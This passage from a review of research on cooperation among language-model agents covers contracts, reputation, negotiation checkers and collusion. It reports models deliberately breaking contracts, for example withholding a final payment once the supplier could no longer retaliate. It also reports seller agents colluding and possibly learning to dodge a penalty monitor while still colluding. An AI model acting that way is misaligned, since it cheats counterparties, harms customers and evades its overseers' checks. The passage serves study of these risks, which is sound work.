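Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that scored higher. They started with equal shares of the six models and ran 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics. Without a mechanism, the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the models that occasionally cooperated disappeared. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. They didn't run this calculation for reputation because partners change too often to give each pair of models a payoff.

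Under these three mechanisms, competition among selfish users favors cooperation. But no model learned anything in the calculation. Much of the gain comes from weaker players such as GPT-4o losing their share of the population, and a new model that could exploit the survivors might reverse the gain.

The models' reasoning was mostly selfish too. GPT-5.2 judged which of 15 kinds of justification it contained, and the most common were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium. Trust and influence over the other player came up often under repetition and reputation but hardly ever under contracts or mediation, where the agents needed them less.

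### Contracts without automatic enforcement

In CoopEval, software applied every payment, so no agent could sign a contract and then break it. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without this enforcement. They play a caterer and a customer over eleven weeks of alternating payments and deliveries, while prices vary and ingredients spoil.

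Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol were given 180 ready-made contracts, with a partner program that complied until the model broke the terms. The models broke the terms in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, when the supplier could no longer retaliate. It earned 366 on average, compared with 344 for a program that kept to the terms.

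Easier contract terms didn't reduce breaches, so the breaches weren't mainly due to contracts being hard to fulfil. A preliminary analysis classed 94 percent of customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 percent of suppliers'. Telling the models not to defect first, or telling them that the relationship would continue, cut the breach rate to between 3 and 13 percent. Suppliers then earned much less than the program that honoured its contracts.

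The contracts the models negotiated themselves had other weaknesses. In one environment with large random shocks, only three of nine pairings agreed on terms that benefited both sides on average. The models didn't add clauses to cover deliveries that fell short unless the prompt suggested it.

The form of a contract also matters. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model crossed a board on which each often needed the other's colored chips. Without contracts, agents failed to deliver 32 percent of the chips they had promised. Contracts that software carried out automatically raised the joint score from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum.

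Contracts written in ordinary language, with a model deciding at each turn whether they applied, did worse than no contract on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished 46 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with an automatic one. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the automatic ones, but agents with them tended to assume everything was settled and stopped making the extra trades they still needed.

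Even enforced contracts can fail if they are too much trouble. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a barter market with 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3. Every agent produced one good and wanted two others, and could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that always cheated. These are the honest agents' average total payoffs in four of the eight conditions:

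| Mechanism | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 |
| Conversation only | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |

A contract took several steps to propose, review and sign, while delegating a trade to the mediator took one step and was free. Agents with contracts completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 with conversation only, and broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due, despite a 6-point penalty. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the small gap between contracts and plain conversation may be chance. The drop in trade is less likely to be chance because it is so large. It couldn't have appeared in CoopEval, where each contract covered one simple game.

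### Checking messages between agents

Companies increasingly connect agents through shared standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol links an agent to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. These standards cover how messages travel, but not whether a negotiation is fair or efficient. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, August 2026) proposes adding negotiation rules to Agent2Agent messages, along with a program that checks each message before passing it on.

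For bargaining, the rules fix the deadline, number the turns and prevent the two sides from together claiming more than the whole of any item. In an auction, each bidder first submits a code computed from its bid and reveals the bid later, so it can't change the bid in between. The checker sends back any message that breaks a firm rule. If an agent makes an offer that is worse for itself than its last one, the checker passes it on but flags it as a possible mistake.

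These checks guarantee that the agents follow the procedure, but they can't guarantee a good deal or detect a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message.

Albayaydh and Zhao tested the system with two small Llama models, each negotiating with itself. In the bargaining task, two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued each unit of A at 2 and each unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75 percent of the maximum. Each cell shows the average share of the maximum in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

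| Model | Free conversation | Rules only | Rules and checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% (10) | 76% (15) | 78% (8) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76% (9) | 84% (7) | 83% (6) |

With the rules, every negotiation ended in a deal. Most had ended in one without them, and the scoring program had missed agreements in two of the smaller model's three apparent failures. The checker made results more consistent but hardly improved the average. The smaller model's results stayed close to what an even split would give.

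In the auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90, and the winner paid the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The bidder who valued the item at 90 won all 60 auctions. In that role, Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 8B did so only once in 30 auctions, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

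Those errors cost nothing against rivals who bid 40 and 65. Against a rival who bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 10 more than its price. Checking only who won would miss this weakness, which could matter in the next auction. All the auctions used the checker, so they don't show whether it helped.

In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they succeeded once in 24 attempts. The prompts for the different conditions were also identical by mistake, so this task can't be used to compare the conditions. The study used only two small models from one family, so it is best read as showing that such checks can be run.

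### What the mechanisms require

| Mechanism | What it needs | What agents often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | a likely next meeting and a memory of earlier ones | memory, since a new instance knows only what its harness passes on |
| Reputation | a lasting identity and a record others can trust | identity, since a principal can replace an agent that has a bad name |
| Contract | proof of a breach and a way to collect payment | their own money, so a penalty has to reach the principal |
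| Mediator | a third party that both sides trust to act for them | a mediator that rival principals accept |

Memory is the easiest of these to supply, because a harness can store a record of past dealings outside the model. Identity is harder. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and end AI agents at will, so agents may not have the stable reputations that long-term reciprocity depends on. The current version of Agent2Agent includes signed "agent cards" that make impersonation harder. But a signature doesn't stop a principal from registering a new agent or putting a different model behind the same card. Albayaydh and Zhao's two Llama models bid so differently that such a swap could make an agent's record misleading.

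Attaching reputations and debts to the principal would help, because the principal can't disappear as easily as an agent can and has something to lose. Contracts would also need a court or platform to decide whether a breach occurred, and a payment that matters to both sides. Tewolde and colleagues note that money can't always make up for what a player loses.

A marketplace that hosts all the agents could provide most of this by keeping records, holding deposits and completing trades, but it would also have its own interests. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned strategies that together exploited the biases of shopping agents.

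### Cooperation against outsiders

All of these tools can also help agents cooperate at someone else's expense. In the pricing market described earlier, a seller charging the monopoly price could gain about 7.4 in a round by undercutting its rival. A contract that made an undercutter pay the rival more than 7.4 would remove that incentive, even if the sellers never met again. A mediator that set both prices would do the same. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) warns that systems that improve matching and pricing can also make tacit coordination easier, and Tewolde and colleagues themselves advise caution because of the risk of collusion.

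One reply is that sellers can already collude through repeated play, so withholding contracts and mediators would not keep prices low. Contracts and mediators may even be easier to police, because a court or platform can refuse to enforce a contract that fixes prices. This works only if the agents depend on that court or platform, which two firms with a private mediator would not.

Regulators can also use rules against collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied markets in which two firms' agents chose how much of several goods to produce, and could collude by dividing the goods between them. In one condition, software checked the public market results and imposed penalties under published rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without these rules and in 5.6 percent with them. Banning collusion in the prompt made no reliable difference. Both the penalties and the measure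 of collusion relied on market results, so the agents may partly have learned to avoid the pattern the software penalized.

Designers can also create markets in which a mediator has nothing to coordinate. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* examines when a game has only one possible outcome even if players can delegate to a powerful intermediary, and shows that this outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Few markets are likely to be simple enough to have only one such outcome.

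None of these replies settles which agreements to allow. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues use the term "boundary problem" for the difficulty of separating harmful collusion from useful cooperation. An analyst can't solve it by looking only at the payoffs of the agents who sign, because two sellers fixing a price may have exactly the same payoff table as two agents swapping useful items. The analyst has to add the customers to the game, with their own payoffs, to tell the two cases apart.
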